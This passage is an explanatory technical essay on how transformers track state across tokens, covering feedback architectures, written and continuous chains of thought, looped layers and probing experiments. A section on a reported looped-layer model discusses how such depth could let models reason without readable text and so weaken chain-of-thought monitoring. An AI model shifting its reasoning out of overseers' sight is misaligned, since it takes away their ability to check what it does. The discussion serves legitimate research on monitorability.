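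The queries depend only on the layer's input, so the layer can compute them for all positions in advance. Once it has the keys and values of positions 1 to 4, it can add their contributions to positions 5 to 8 in one operation instead of fetching the same keys and values from memory four times. For N tokens, this cuts memory traffic from roughly N² to N log N. The Feedback Transformer can't use this method because its queries depend on results from higher layers at earlier positions.

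Even with this saving, a 12-layer Recurrent Transformer with 300 million parameters trained at 42,000 tokens per second, compared with 132,000 for an ordinary transformer. The recurrent model made somewhat better predictions, with a loss of 2.867 instead of 2.896. A wider six-layer version with as many parameters reached 2.860, also better than the 2.892 of a 24-layer ordinary transformer. Results at 150 million parameters were similar. One-layer versions did better than one-layer transformers on several small synthetic tasks, including copying, but Oncescu and colleagues did not test permutations.

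This design removes the limit on successive updates but hardly helps with results computed in late layers. In the "bank" example, later positions could read the river sense in layer 6 instead of layer 7, but still not in layers 1 to 5.

Other designs pass a vector from each position to the next and approximate the recurrence during training. The network first processes the whole text without feedback. It then processes the text again and gives each position the vector that the previous position produced in the first pass. With more passes, the vectors get closer to what token-by-token processing would produce. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) and *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) all use some form of this method, as do Cai and colleagues.

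| Design | Largest model | Vector passed on | Where it enters at the next token | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T²MLR | 1.7 billion parameters | Output of a middle layer | An earlier middle layer | 16 extra passes through the middle layers |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | 1 billion | Output of the top layer | The input, merged with the token's own vector | Several passes, only late in training |
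| Latent Recurrent Transformer | 2.1 billion | Output of an upper-middle layer | Every layer | One pass, then one more in two halves |
| State Stream Transformer V2 | 27 billion | Output of each layer | The same layer, just before its feed-forward part | Two passes |

*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a finer-grained version. It sends the output of each attention or feed-forward sublayer to the next position, where sublayers at the same depth or lower receive it. It also adds the final vector to the next input.

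It isn't clear which layer's vector is best to pass on. In Cai and colleagues' 30-layer model with 135 million parameters, feedback within layers 13 to 18 raised the average score on seven language tests from 42.8% to 44.1%, while feedback through the whole network raised it only to 43.4%. Huang and colleagues also got their best result from an upper-middle layer, but the top layer was almost as good.

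### Lower loss without a long chain of updates

Of these four designs, T²MLR has the clearest test of state tracking. Wang and colleagues trained models on up to 400 billion tokens and report lower loss and better results on mathematics, coding and general language tests. Their models matched or came close to ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. These gains don't show what the models use the feedback for. The feedback could supply the next token with useful features of the sentence that the low layers would otherwise recompute.

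Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of feedback does not come mainly from updating a state across long stretches of text. They compared eight-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens, measuring loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text given the model's predictions. An ordinary transformer scored 1.082. Exact feedback, which took 256 sequential stages per sequence, lowered this to 1.066. Their approximate method took only three stages and reached 1.070, three quarters of the improvement. If the benefit had come mainly from long-range updates, so short a chain should have lost most of it.

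They also tried reading a 1,024-token prompt in one ordinary pass and starting the feedback only at its last token. On the next 1,024 tokens, this raised the loss by 0.0008 bits per byte compared with running the feedback through the whole prompt, whereas adding the feedback to a 20-layer model had lowered its loss by about 0.013. On ordinary text, these models gain very little from a chain of updates running through the prompt. The same experiment on a long sequence of swaps would better test whether such a chain helps, since ordinary text may seldom require one.

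The training method may discourage the model from carrying a state. With two passes, the training signal covers only a few links of the chain, but when the model is in use, the chain grows as long as the text. T²MLR's 16 passes are less restrictive. In its four-layer model, they amount to 64 consecutive layers, more than enough for 32 updates that take one layer each.

Aviss modified Google's Gemma 3 27B and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with one, two, three and four passes per token. With four passes on every question, the model scored 42.9%, lower than the 46.0% scored by the same base model with the same fine-tuning but no feedback. Aviss's headline score of 61.1% counts a question as solved if any of the four settings gave the right answer. A user who doesn't know the answers can't choose the setting this way.

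With one pass per token, the model got 101 questions right, against 91 for the baseline. A second run that differed only in how the software batched the questions got 109. Batching should not matter, yet it changed the score by eight questions, almost as much as the ten-question gain over the baseline. Each layer also takes only 2.4% to 3.5% of its input from the previous position's stored vector, so the direct contribution from two positions back is about a thousandth. This design seems unlikely to keep track of a coin easily for hundreds of tokens, although later computation can amplify a weak signal.

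### Feedback or retrieval

The main argument for feedback is that many facts about a situation ought to be available without deliberate effort. Mozer and colleagues accept that a model may need to write out its reasoning for a calculus problem, but they find it odd that it should have to keep restating how two characters in a book are related. Written reasoning also takes up space in the context window. After training, feedback adds little time to generation. Huang and colleagues measured 9% more time per generated token, and Cai and colleagues measured at most about 8%.

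However, an ordinary transformer can look back at the text, which is often enough. Mozer and colleagues mention the latch problem from the 1990s, in which a network has to remember one bit from the start of a long sequence. This was hard for the recurrent networks of the time and helped motivate the LSTM, but a transformer can look up the bit. The language models in the box experiments likewise gathered most of what they needed when they reached the question.

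Ordinary transformers also train faster. T²MLR takes two to four times as long, and Cai and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer given the same training time can overtake their 135-million-parameter model on language tests. Huang and colleagues report an advantage at equal computation, but they count their method as using twice the normal computation, and they measured its training steps as taking about three times as long. Their 2.1-billion-parameter model reached 0.695 bits per byte after 40 tokens per parameter, and the ordinary version reached 0.694 after 120, which should take about the same time. By that estimate, the two models perform about equally for the same training time, although the feedback model needed only a third as much text and better software might make it train faster.

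For most current uses, the case for retrieval seems stronger. It is weakest when no earlier token states the answer, such as after hundreds of swaps. On these tasks, the small feedback networks clearly outperform ordinary transformers of the same depth. But Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues can also help, and they still allow parallel training.

Training an ordinary transformer first and adding the feedback connections later takes less computation than training with feedback from the start. Mozer and colleagues suggest this approach, and Wang and colleagues add the connections towards the end of training. Cai and colleagues added a feedback path to a finished model with 1.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned it briefly on mathematics. It solved 39.9% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, compared with 35.8% for the same model fine-tuned without feedback. On the harder problems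 in MATH-500, it solved 18.0% instead of 12.8%. One could test whether the added path carries a state by giving both versions long sequences of swaps, then replacing the vector passed between two tokens with one from a different sequence. If later answers matched the arrangement from that other sequence, updated for the remaining swaps, the model would be tracking the objects incrementally.

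## Reasoning steps as carried state: written thoughts, continuous thoughts and looped layers

Feedback connections carry a late-layer result to the early layers at the next token, but they require a different network. An ordinary transformer can get much the same effect by writing the result down. The top layer's output determines the next token, the software adds that token to the text, and layer 1 then processes it. Researchers call the text a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Some models feed back a vector instead of a token. Others run the same layers several times before producing each token, which gives them more steps but doesn't by itself return the result to the bottom layer at the next position.

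### Writing the arrangement after each swap

Suppose Mira's row starts as ABC and she makes the same four swaps as before. The model reads the whole story, then writes the arrangement that results from each swap, using one token per arrangement.

| Latest arrangement in the text | Swap the model looks up | Arrangement it writes |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | left and middle | BAC |
| BAC | middle and right | BCA |
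| BCA | left and right | ACB |
| ACB | left and middle | CAB |

In every row, the network works out which swap comes next, looks it up and applies it to the latest arrangement. Computing each result still takes several layers, but the next swap starts again at the first layer. A network with enough layers for one swap can therefore handle a thousand. This is incremental tracking, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), with the state kept in the text.

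Written thoughts have to store the state in tokens, though, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. That is enough to identify any of the 120 arrangements of five objects, but a chess position takes many tokens.

Written steps also avoid the slow training of feedback networks. If the training text already contains the intermediate states, every position has the correct previous state in its input, and the network can process all positions at once. Training has to go token by token only when the model must produce its own reasoning, as in reinforcement learning.

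### How much written steps add in theory

A transformer of fixed depth and limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it writes no intermediate tokens before answering. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li et al., 2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer can carry out any circuit of T gates if it writes T tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, and the network computes the next by attending to the tokens that hold that gate's inputs and combining them. A deeper circuit may therefore need more tokens, while the number of layers stays the same.

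*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how the benefit of written reasoning depends on the number of tokens. For an input of length n, about log n written tokens add little. With a number of tokens proportional to n, transformers can recognise every regular language, which is enough to track five shuffled objects through any number of swaps. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume a slightly modified form of normalisation.

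Both papers prove only that suitable weights exist, but models do seem to learn this method easily in training. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues found that written steps greatly improved small transformers' accuracy at composing rearrangements of five objects, especially in the shallowest networks. Lee's test of Qwen3.8-27B on the same problem showed a similar gain.

### Changing a value in the written reasoning

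A model that writes correct steps may still work out its answer from the question instead of from those steps. An experimenter can test for this by replacing BCA in the table with BAC. A model that relies on its written state will then continue with CAB and ACB, while a model that goes back to the story will continue with ACB and CAB, the same states it would have written without the change.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this kind of test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they had fine-tuned on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The written steps for the grid task give the best total for reaching each cell, which is the cell's own number plus the larger of the totals above it and to its left.

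The model was almost always right when it wrote out the steps, but without them it began to struggle with three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. It did just as well or better when the researchers removed the words from the steps and kept only numbers and symbols, so the values seem to matter more than the explanation.

The researchers then replaced one intermediate value in each solution with a random number and calculated what should follow from it. In 8493 × 7, for example, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a carry of 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model gave 59471 instead of 59451, which is the correct result with the new carry. The final answers often changed as calculated, though less reliably in multiplication than in the grid task.

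The most common cause of failure in multiplication was a shortcut. In one case, researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by the digit 1. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still gave the original product for that step. It had evidently learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1, without using the digits it had just written.

These results are good evidence of carried state in a model trained to solve problems this way, but weaker evidence about reasoning in general. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into language models' reasoning and found that the effect on the answers varied widely by task.

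### Coconut: a vector in place of a word

Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). After the question, the network temporarily stops choosing words and uses the final-layer vector at each position directly as the input at the next. It then switches back to words to finish its answer. Each of these vectors, called a continuous thought, can hold much more information than a single token.

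The network first learns to write out its reasoning. Training then replaces the written steps in stages, starting with the first step. For the four swaps, with one thought per step, the stages would look like this:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| Initial | BAC, BCA, ACB, CAB |
| 1 | thought, BCA, ACB, CAB |
| 2 | thought, thought, ACB, CAB |
| 3 | thought, thought, thought, CAB |

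At every stage, the network learns only from its predictions of the remaining words. The thoughts only have to help with those predictions, so the first thought doesn't have to represent BAC. Each thought depends on the one before, so the network has to compute them in sequence even during training.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles. ProntoQA requires deductions about invented categories, and ProsQA requires a longer search through statements about such categories, many of which don't lead to the answer. In an important comparison, they kept the same stages but replaced the thoughts with copies of a fixed filler token, which gives the network the same extra positions to compute in but returns nothing from the top layer to the bottom.

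| Correct answers | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Filler in place of thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Continuous thoughts scored 97.0% on ProsQA, clearly above written ones, but filler tokens did about as well, so the gain must come mainly from the training stages and the extra positions. ProsQA takes at most six reasoning steps, and GPT-2 has 12 layers, so the network may have had enough depth without feedback. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts beat filler by ten percentage points, which suggests that feeding the vectors back helps there.

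### Whether continuous thoughts hold the intermediate state

Hao and colleagues decoded some continuous thoughts by applying the network's output layer to them. One problem asked how far James runs in a week if he runs 3 sprints of 60 metres 3 times a week. The first thought decoded to both "180" and "9". Either could be the first intermediate result in calculating the answer, 540, but a written chain of thought would have had to start with one of them.

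*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues, develops this idea for graphs. They proved that a two-layer transformer can find which nodes are reachable from a given start if each thought is a blend of the vectors for all the nodes reached so far. The next thought adds the nodes one step further on. The set of reached nodes is a state in the full sense, because the next set depends only on it and the graph's connections. Small trained models developed similar blends without being explicitly trained to.

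Zhenyi Shen and colleagues could also often read the correct intermediate results from the thoughts of their model CODI (2025) on short arithmetic problems. But decoding is a form of probing, so it doesn't show that later steps use the result. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Yuyi Zhang and colleagues disturbed Coconut's thoughts and found that its answers hardly changed, while similar changes to written reasoning clearly affected the answers. On multiple-choice and reading questions, Coconut models relied heavily on accidental patterns in the data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts work more like placeholders than like steps of reasoning.

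The difference may come partly from training. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written numbers in their two tasks with latent tokens, but they trained the network to produce a specific code for each number, with ten entries per digit. Accuracy hardly changed on multiplication but fell by 9 points on one grid size. These latent tokens contain the intermediate values because the network was trained to put them there. Coconut's training doesn't require this, so its network can solve a task without storing those values.

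The latent tokens also show how much computation the model can do between two steps. When the researchers merged neighbouring values, so that each token required up to three rounds of comparing and adding, the model got almost every number of more than two digits wrong. Probes could not read the next value before about layer 20 of the model's 28. Unless the model fed that value back as input, later positions could use it only in the few layers above that.

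### Looped layers raise the limit

Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, names Nanbeige 4.2 as the first notable model with published weights to loop its layers. It runs its 22 layers twice, so it does as much layer computation as a 44-layer network but stores only 22 layers of weights. Jonas Geiping and colleagues released Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, in 2025. It repeats four middle layers, 32 times on average during training and up to 64 times in use. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) describes adding loops to a model that has already been pretrained.

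Write h(r, t) for the vector at position t after pass r. In the simplest design,

h(r, t) = F( h(r−1, 1), …, h(r−1, t) ),

which is the formula for an ordinary transformer, except that F is the same every time. If one pass applies one swap, the arrangement after swap t appears at least one pass later than the arrangement after swap t − 1. With 32 passes, the network can follow 32 swaps this way, and the 33rd has nowhere to go. As Mozer and colleagues note, more passes raise this limit without removing it. A scan would get much further, but its reach is also finite.

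Loops can also help with recomputation. At the final position, the network could look up and apply the first swap in pass 1, the second in pass 2, and so on. It would update the arrangement step by step, but only within that position, and would have to start again at the next one. The network would need more passes for longer stories.

### What one pass can read from another

The formula assumes that each pass has its own key-value cache. With 32 passes, the repeated layers need 32 sets of keys and values, so some designs save memory by sharing them between passes. Whether the limit holds depends on how they share them.

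| Keys and values that a pass reads at earlier positions | Example | Effect on a chain of updates across positions |
|---|---|---|
| Those from the same pass | Simplest design | Limited by the number of passes |
| Those from the first pass only | An option in Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) | Extra passes don't lengthen it |
| The latest in a shared slot | An option in Huginn | Can grow with every generated token |

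In Mixture-of-Recursions, a small learned component sets how many passes each token gets. If every pass reuses the keys and values from the first pass, later passes can do more computation on what earlier positions stored then, but they cannot use the results of those positions' later passes.

Huginn's option has the opposite effect. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, gives an example with ten passes and room for five sets of keys and values. Pass 6 overwrites what pass 1 stored, pass 7 overwrites what pass 2 stored, and so on. When the model starts the next token, pass 1 therefore reads the earlier token's results from pass 6 instead of pass 1. This is a feedback connection, because a late result reaches an early pass. A state could gain five more passes of processing with each token, however few passes each token gets. Huginn can also carry state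 forward more directly, by starting the loop for a new token from the previous token's final state.

When a model reads a prompt, it usually runs pass 1 at all positions before any position reaches pass 6, so pass 1 can't use pass 6 results from earlier positions. The shared slots can therefore carry a growing chain through text the model generates, but not through a prompt it reads in parallel.

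### What is known about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"* (Kahn, 2026) says that only part of the model uses the technique.

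OpenAI itself has disclosed much less. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't confirm or deny that the model has loops, but promised more details later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, doesn't mention recurrence. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning but not architecture.

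Developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this method as imperfect but promising. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research fears that more loops could let models reason almost entirely without writing (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its researcher Tomek Korbak attributed this to greater intelligence, not the architecture (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*). Raschka considers looping a tiny change that need not hide a model's reasoning.

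Nothing public shows that Astra carries anything between tokens except through attention and text. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) infers that it doesn't, because The Information compared the technique to Huginn's, and guesses that it makes three or four passes. But the resemblance is inconclusive, because Huginn has a cache option. Baert notes that Pachocki's figure is inconclusive too, because Pachocki didn't say whether it covers one token or a whole answer. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure that would make this clear. It is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token.

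Baert also tested Astra on long chains of small calculations, with no written reasoning. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could, before its success rate fell to half. Astra was guessing some results from statistical patterns, so Baert added versions of the test that make this harder, including one made up only of swaps. Every model did worse on these versions, but Astra still handled chains about three times as long as any other OpenAI model tested.

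This large jump is weak evidence of hidden feedback. All the calculations were in the prompt, where shared slots wouldn't help if Astra reads it in parallel. Extra depth alone might explain the result. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the length of task a model can do without writing. By that estimate, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 could do tasks about six times as long, though task length in that study meant something different from the number of calculations. A better test would have Astra write meaningless filler between the prompt and its answer. If the number of swaps it can follow kept rising in step with the amount of filler, something other than the text would probably be carrying the arrangement from token to token.

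## How experiments tell carried state from recomputation

A model that names the right cup after a series of swaps could have updated the coin's position after each swap, combined the swaps in blocks, or recomputed the position from the opening line. To find out which, researchers read or alter what the model stores along the way. The table lists the main experimental designs and the result to expect if the model uses each method.

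| Design | Incremental tracking | Recomputation | Stored partial results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the whole state before any question | Whole state readable after every event | Readable only if the model recomputes everything at every token | Separate facts or merged events readable, but not the whole state |
| Restore a prefix, layer by layer | Necessary prefix grows by one position per layer | First event is enough until the final position has read it | In a scan, necessary prefix doubles with each layer |
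| Substitute one position's hidden state | Later answers follow the substituted state | Later answers stay the same | Small effect unless the experimenter replaces several positions |
| Edit a stored state and watch later positions | Later answers fit the edited state, updated for new events | Only the edited position's own answer changes | Only answers that use the edited piece change |
| Block attention to tokens before a cut-off | Answers survive | Answers that depend on earlier tokens fail | Answers survive if the remaining tokens hold enough pieces |
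| Vary the order and repetition of events | Histories that lead to the same state get the same answers | The same, if the method is exact | Errors where a shortcut ignores order or merges repeated items |
| Train earlier positions without signals from later ones | Large loss, unless the state also helps with the next token | Little loss | Loss depends on whether the pieces help with the next token |

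Carried state and recomputation predict many of the same results, so one result rarely distinguishes them. Editing a model's internal representations is most informative when the experimenter checks the effect at later positions, but the experiments that edited Othello and chess board representations checked only the next move.

### Training without a signal from later positions

During ordinary training, an error at one position also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions it drew on. The model can therefore learn to store information at a position even when only later positions need it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. In the alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, the model computes at each position only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

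One experiment used myopic models, in which later positions could still read the vectors at earlier ones, but training did not use errors at later positions to adjust how the model computed those vectors. The increase in loss compared with ordinary training measures how much the model gains from pre-caching, which means computing information at earlier positions because later ones will need it.

They first built a task that requires pre-caching. The input at step n is a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 0 or 1, and the correct output is

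yₙ = zₙ [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) xₙ.

The network has to repeat the current number when the switch is off and add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. A two-layer network can do this if layer 1 computes each number's sine at that number's own position, where the sine isn't needed, and layer 2 adds up the previous ten sines. Otherwise, layer 2 has to compute all ten sines at once from the raw numbers.

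With the switch on 30% of the time, the loss was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering 0. With the switch on 1% of the time, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10, even though the network then never needs about nine in ten of the sines. After layer 1, linear probes could read each position's own sine but none of the earlier ones. The network thus stored separate terms and added them late, rather than keeping a running total.

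The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read from earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In Pythia models, which Wu and colleagues fine-tuned from existing checkpoints, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

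They also trained GPT-2 to multiply numbers padded with zeros. Longer padding helped the ordinary model, which got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right when the padding doubled their length. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% with longer padding. The ordinary model apparently used the extra positions for computation that myopic training doesn't reward.

A model can have a small gap and still reuse some earlier computation. The state of an Othello board helps predict the next move, so even a myopic network benefits from computing it, and later positions could then reuse it.

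*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. Differences in method may explain part of why the gap is larger. Wu and colleagues blocked the signal at the vectors from which later positions compute keys and values, so the key and value weights could still learn. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after the keys and values are computed, which also makes it harder for the model to learn which positions to attend to.

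Their Othello experiment is more relevant to carried state. They retrained a network and split the learning signal for each square into three parts: the signal from errors on the next move, the signal from errors on later moves that passed back through the current position, and the signal from learning at other positions, which share the same weights. For squares that didn't affect the legal next moves, the first part was indistinguishable from zero and the other two were positive. The network still learned these squares, though less accurately. Most of the signal came through the shared weights, but the smaller contribution from later moves is evidence that later positions read board information stored at earlier ones.

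Rofin and colleagues also removed single features from Gemma 2's vectors and compared the effects on the next token and on later tokens. Features related to code and other formal text were more likely to have an unusually high or low ratio between these effects. The experiment shows which features affect later tokens, but not whether the model updates those features. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models carried information about distant tokens when their training task required it, and otherwise mainly about the next few tokens.

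### Two routes to the same intersection

If a model keeps only a state, its predictions should not depend on how that state was reached. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this in transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride lists an origin, a destination and a series of directions, such as north or southwest. The state is the taxi's current intersection and destination.

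For the compression test, the researchers took two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and generated continuations after one of them. The model accepted a continuation if it gave every turn a probability above 1%. The pair passed if the model also accepted these continuations after the other route. The distinction test used pairs of routes to different states. It took the shortest continuations that are legal from only one of the two states and measured how many the model accepted after the route to that state but rejected after the other route.

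| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Checking only whether the next move is legal can miss such failures. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The failures also affected the taxi networks' routes. When random detours replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%.

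Vafa and colleagues got similar results with Othello and seating puzzles. An Othello network trained on championship games did poorly on both tests, while one trained on random games did well. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle with three people but treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time.

The test measures consistency, not whether a network carries a state. A network could pass by recomputing the intersection perfectly from all the turns, and one that carried the intersection forward would fail if its errors grew.

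Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, later looked for the same consistency in another way. They fine-tuned models on small datasets that gave each state a random label, then checked whether different histories leading to one state received the same label. Their Othello models tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that squares irrelevant to the next move get a weaker learning signal.

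*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) compares internal vectors directly and finds that vectors for different routes with the same position and goal became more alike when models were trained to predict several tokens ahead. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares active neurons instead and reports that models that write out intermediate steps separate states almost perfectly.

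### Erasing positions from the cache

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the 48-layer taxi network trained on random walks. To find how the network represents an intersection, they averaged its vectors at that intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. At layer 18, they could read the taxi's location from the resulting representations almost perfectly.

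They then tested whether the network works out its location from earlier locations or from the list of turns. They removed the location code from the vectors at every earlier turn, leaving the origin and destination intact, then recomputed the cached keys and values and reran only the latest token.

| Edit, on rides of 27 to 34 turns | Current intersection read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
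| Remove information about the turns | 99.0% |
| Remove a random part of the same size as the location code | 99.8% |
| Remove all earlier locations | 14.8% |
| Remove all but the latest earlier location | 60.0% |
| Remove all but the latest six | 91.7% |
| Remove all but the latest twenty | 99.2% |

The network evidently relies on stored locations, mostly recent ones. On rides of two to four turns, accuracy was still 69.2% with no earlier locations, so the network can probably also apply a few turns directly to the origin.

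Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network keeps a running estimate of its position instead of recomputing it. This is some of the best evidence that a transformer trained only to predict the next token reuses a state. But at most 18 successive updates can fit below layer 18, so the network can't have updated the location separately at each of 30 turns. It seems to combine locations stored at many positions, much as Othello-GPT seems to combine rough boards. In another test, they inserted the code for an intersection into an artificial prompt and then gave the network one turn. At the next token, the code for the correct new intersection grew most for 76.6% of the streets tested, so the network can often update an inserted location by one turn. Inserting a location during a real ride and following it over several turns would show whether the network keeps updating it.

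Their results change how to interpret the 50% compression score. The location code was correct at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, during difficult continuations. Moving the goal farther away made the continuations longer and lowered the score from 98.3% to 16.7%, but the researchers could still read the shared intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases. This explanation doesn't apply to the shortest-path networks, where the location code was much less reliable.

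A coarser version of the same test blocks attention to all tokens before a cut-off. An experimenter could let a model read Mira's first three swaps normally, then prevent all later tokens from attending to anything before the third swap. A model that has stored "left" at the third swap could still follow the fourth. Toshniwal and colleagues instead trained chess models with a limited attention window, so those models could adapt to the limit.

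### How these tests can mislead

A probe can compute some of what it appears to read from the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* cites earlier results in which nonlinear probes got 26.2% of squares wrong on a network with random weights, compared with 1.7% on the trained one. The probes were therefore right about nearly three quarters of the squares before the network had learned anything. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by probing for a sine that has almost no linear relation to the input number.

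A network may also not use a fact that a probe can read from it. Vafa and colleagues' probe found the right intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-path network. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the location code in such a network, the next turn changed as expected in most trials at only 14.9% of intersections, compared with 94.0% in the random-walk network. But they could reliably read few intersections from this code in the shortest-path network, so their edits may have missed the code it uses. The single-layer Othello network is a clearer case, because editing its readable board didn't change its moves to match.

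If the state is spread over several positions, replacing one of them can make a model look as if it recomputes the state. The taxi network reached 60.0% accuracy with one remaining location, but near-perfect accuracy required twenty. The same caution applies to the substitutions Grant and colleagues made in counting networks.

Blocking attention puts a model in a situation it never met in training. Attention weights always add up to 1, so the remaining tokens get more weight than usual, and the model may fail even if it has stored the state. Unfamiliar conditions can matter a lot even without blocking, as the taxi network shows. States late in a ride but still far from the goal made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in a harder test, yet they accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn. A useful control would be to restate the coin's place after the cut-off.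 If the model still fails, the block itself caused the failure.

Finally, putting the question at the end favours late retrieval. Tang and colleagues point out that a causal model can't single out the queried box to track until it reads which box the question is about. A model that could track one box well might therefore seem unable to track anything.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Layers | Training target | When the model needs the state | Apparent method |
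|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2 | Next token | At every response | Recounts the tokens |
| Shuffled objects | 12 | Arrangement after every shuffle | At every token | Merges blocks of shuffles |
| Hidden process | 1 | Next token | At every token | Adds up separate clues |
| Othello | 8 | Next move | At every move | Combines rough earlier boards |
| Chess | 6 | Full position after every move | At every move | Unknown |
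| Taxi rides | 48 | Next turn | At every turn | Combines recent locations |
| Boxes | Dozens | Ordinary text and code | At the final question | Combines separate events late |
| Sentiment at commas | Dozens | Ordinary text | At a later word | Reads a stored summary |

Limited depth explains why the small networks don't update long sequences one event at a time. It doesn't explain the box results, where a model has more layers than there are instructions, and it doesn't determine which alternative a network learns. That probably depends partly on the task, since shuffles are easier to merge than Othello moves.

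Training, timing and wording may all help explain why the box models differ from the networks that Li and colleagues trained on shuffles. Training with the correct state at every token doesn't seem essential, because the taxi network was trained only to predict the next turn, yet it stored its location throughout the ride. But almost every turn depends on that location, so training still rewarded the network for computing it.

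Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that next-token training gives transformers no inherent reason to compress the past into a state. They added a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. With this addition, Beckmann and colleagues could read 94.8% of street connections from a smaller taxi network, up from 81.9%, but its compression score rose only from 52.3% to 55.6%. The extra training rewards vectors that change as if the model updated them step by step. But the transformer still can't read its previous final-layer vector, and may compute each one afresh.

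Some differences between networks remain unexplained. Two taxi networks of the same size, trained with the same objective on different kinds and numbers of routes through the same city, scored 5% and 50% on compression. In Li and colleagues' experiments, changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a network learned.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

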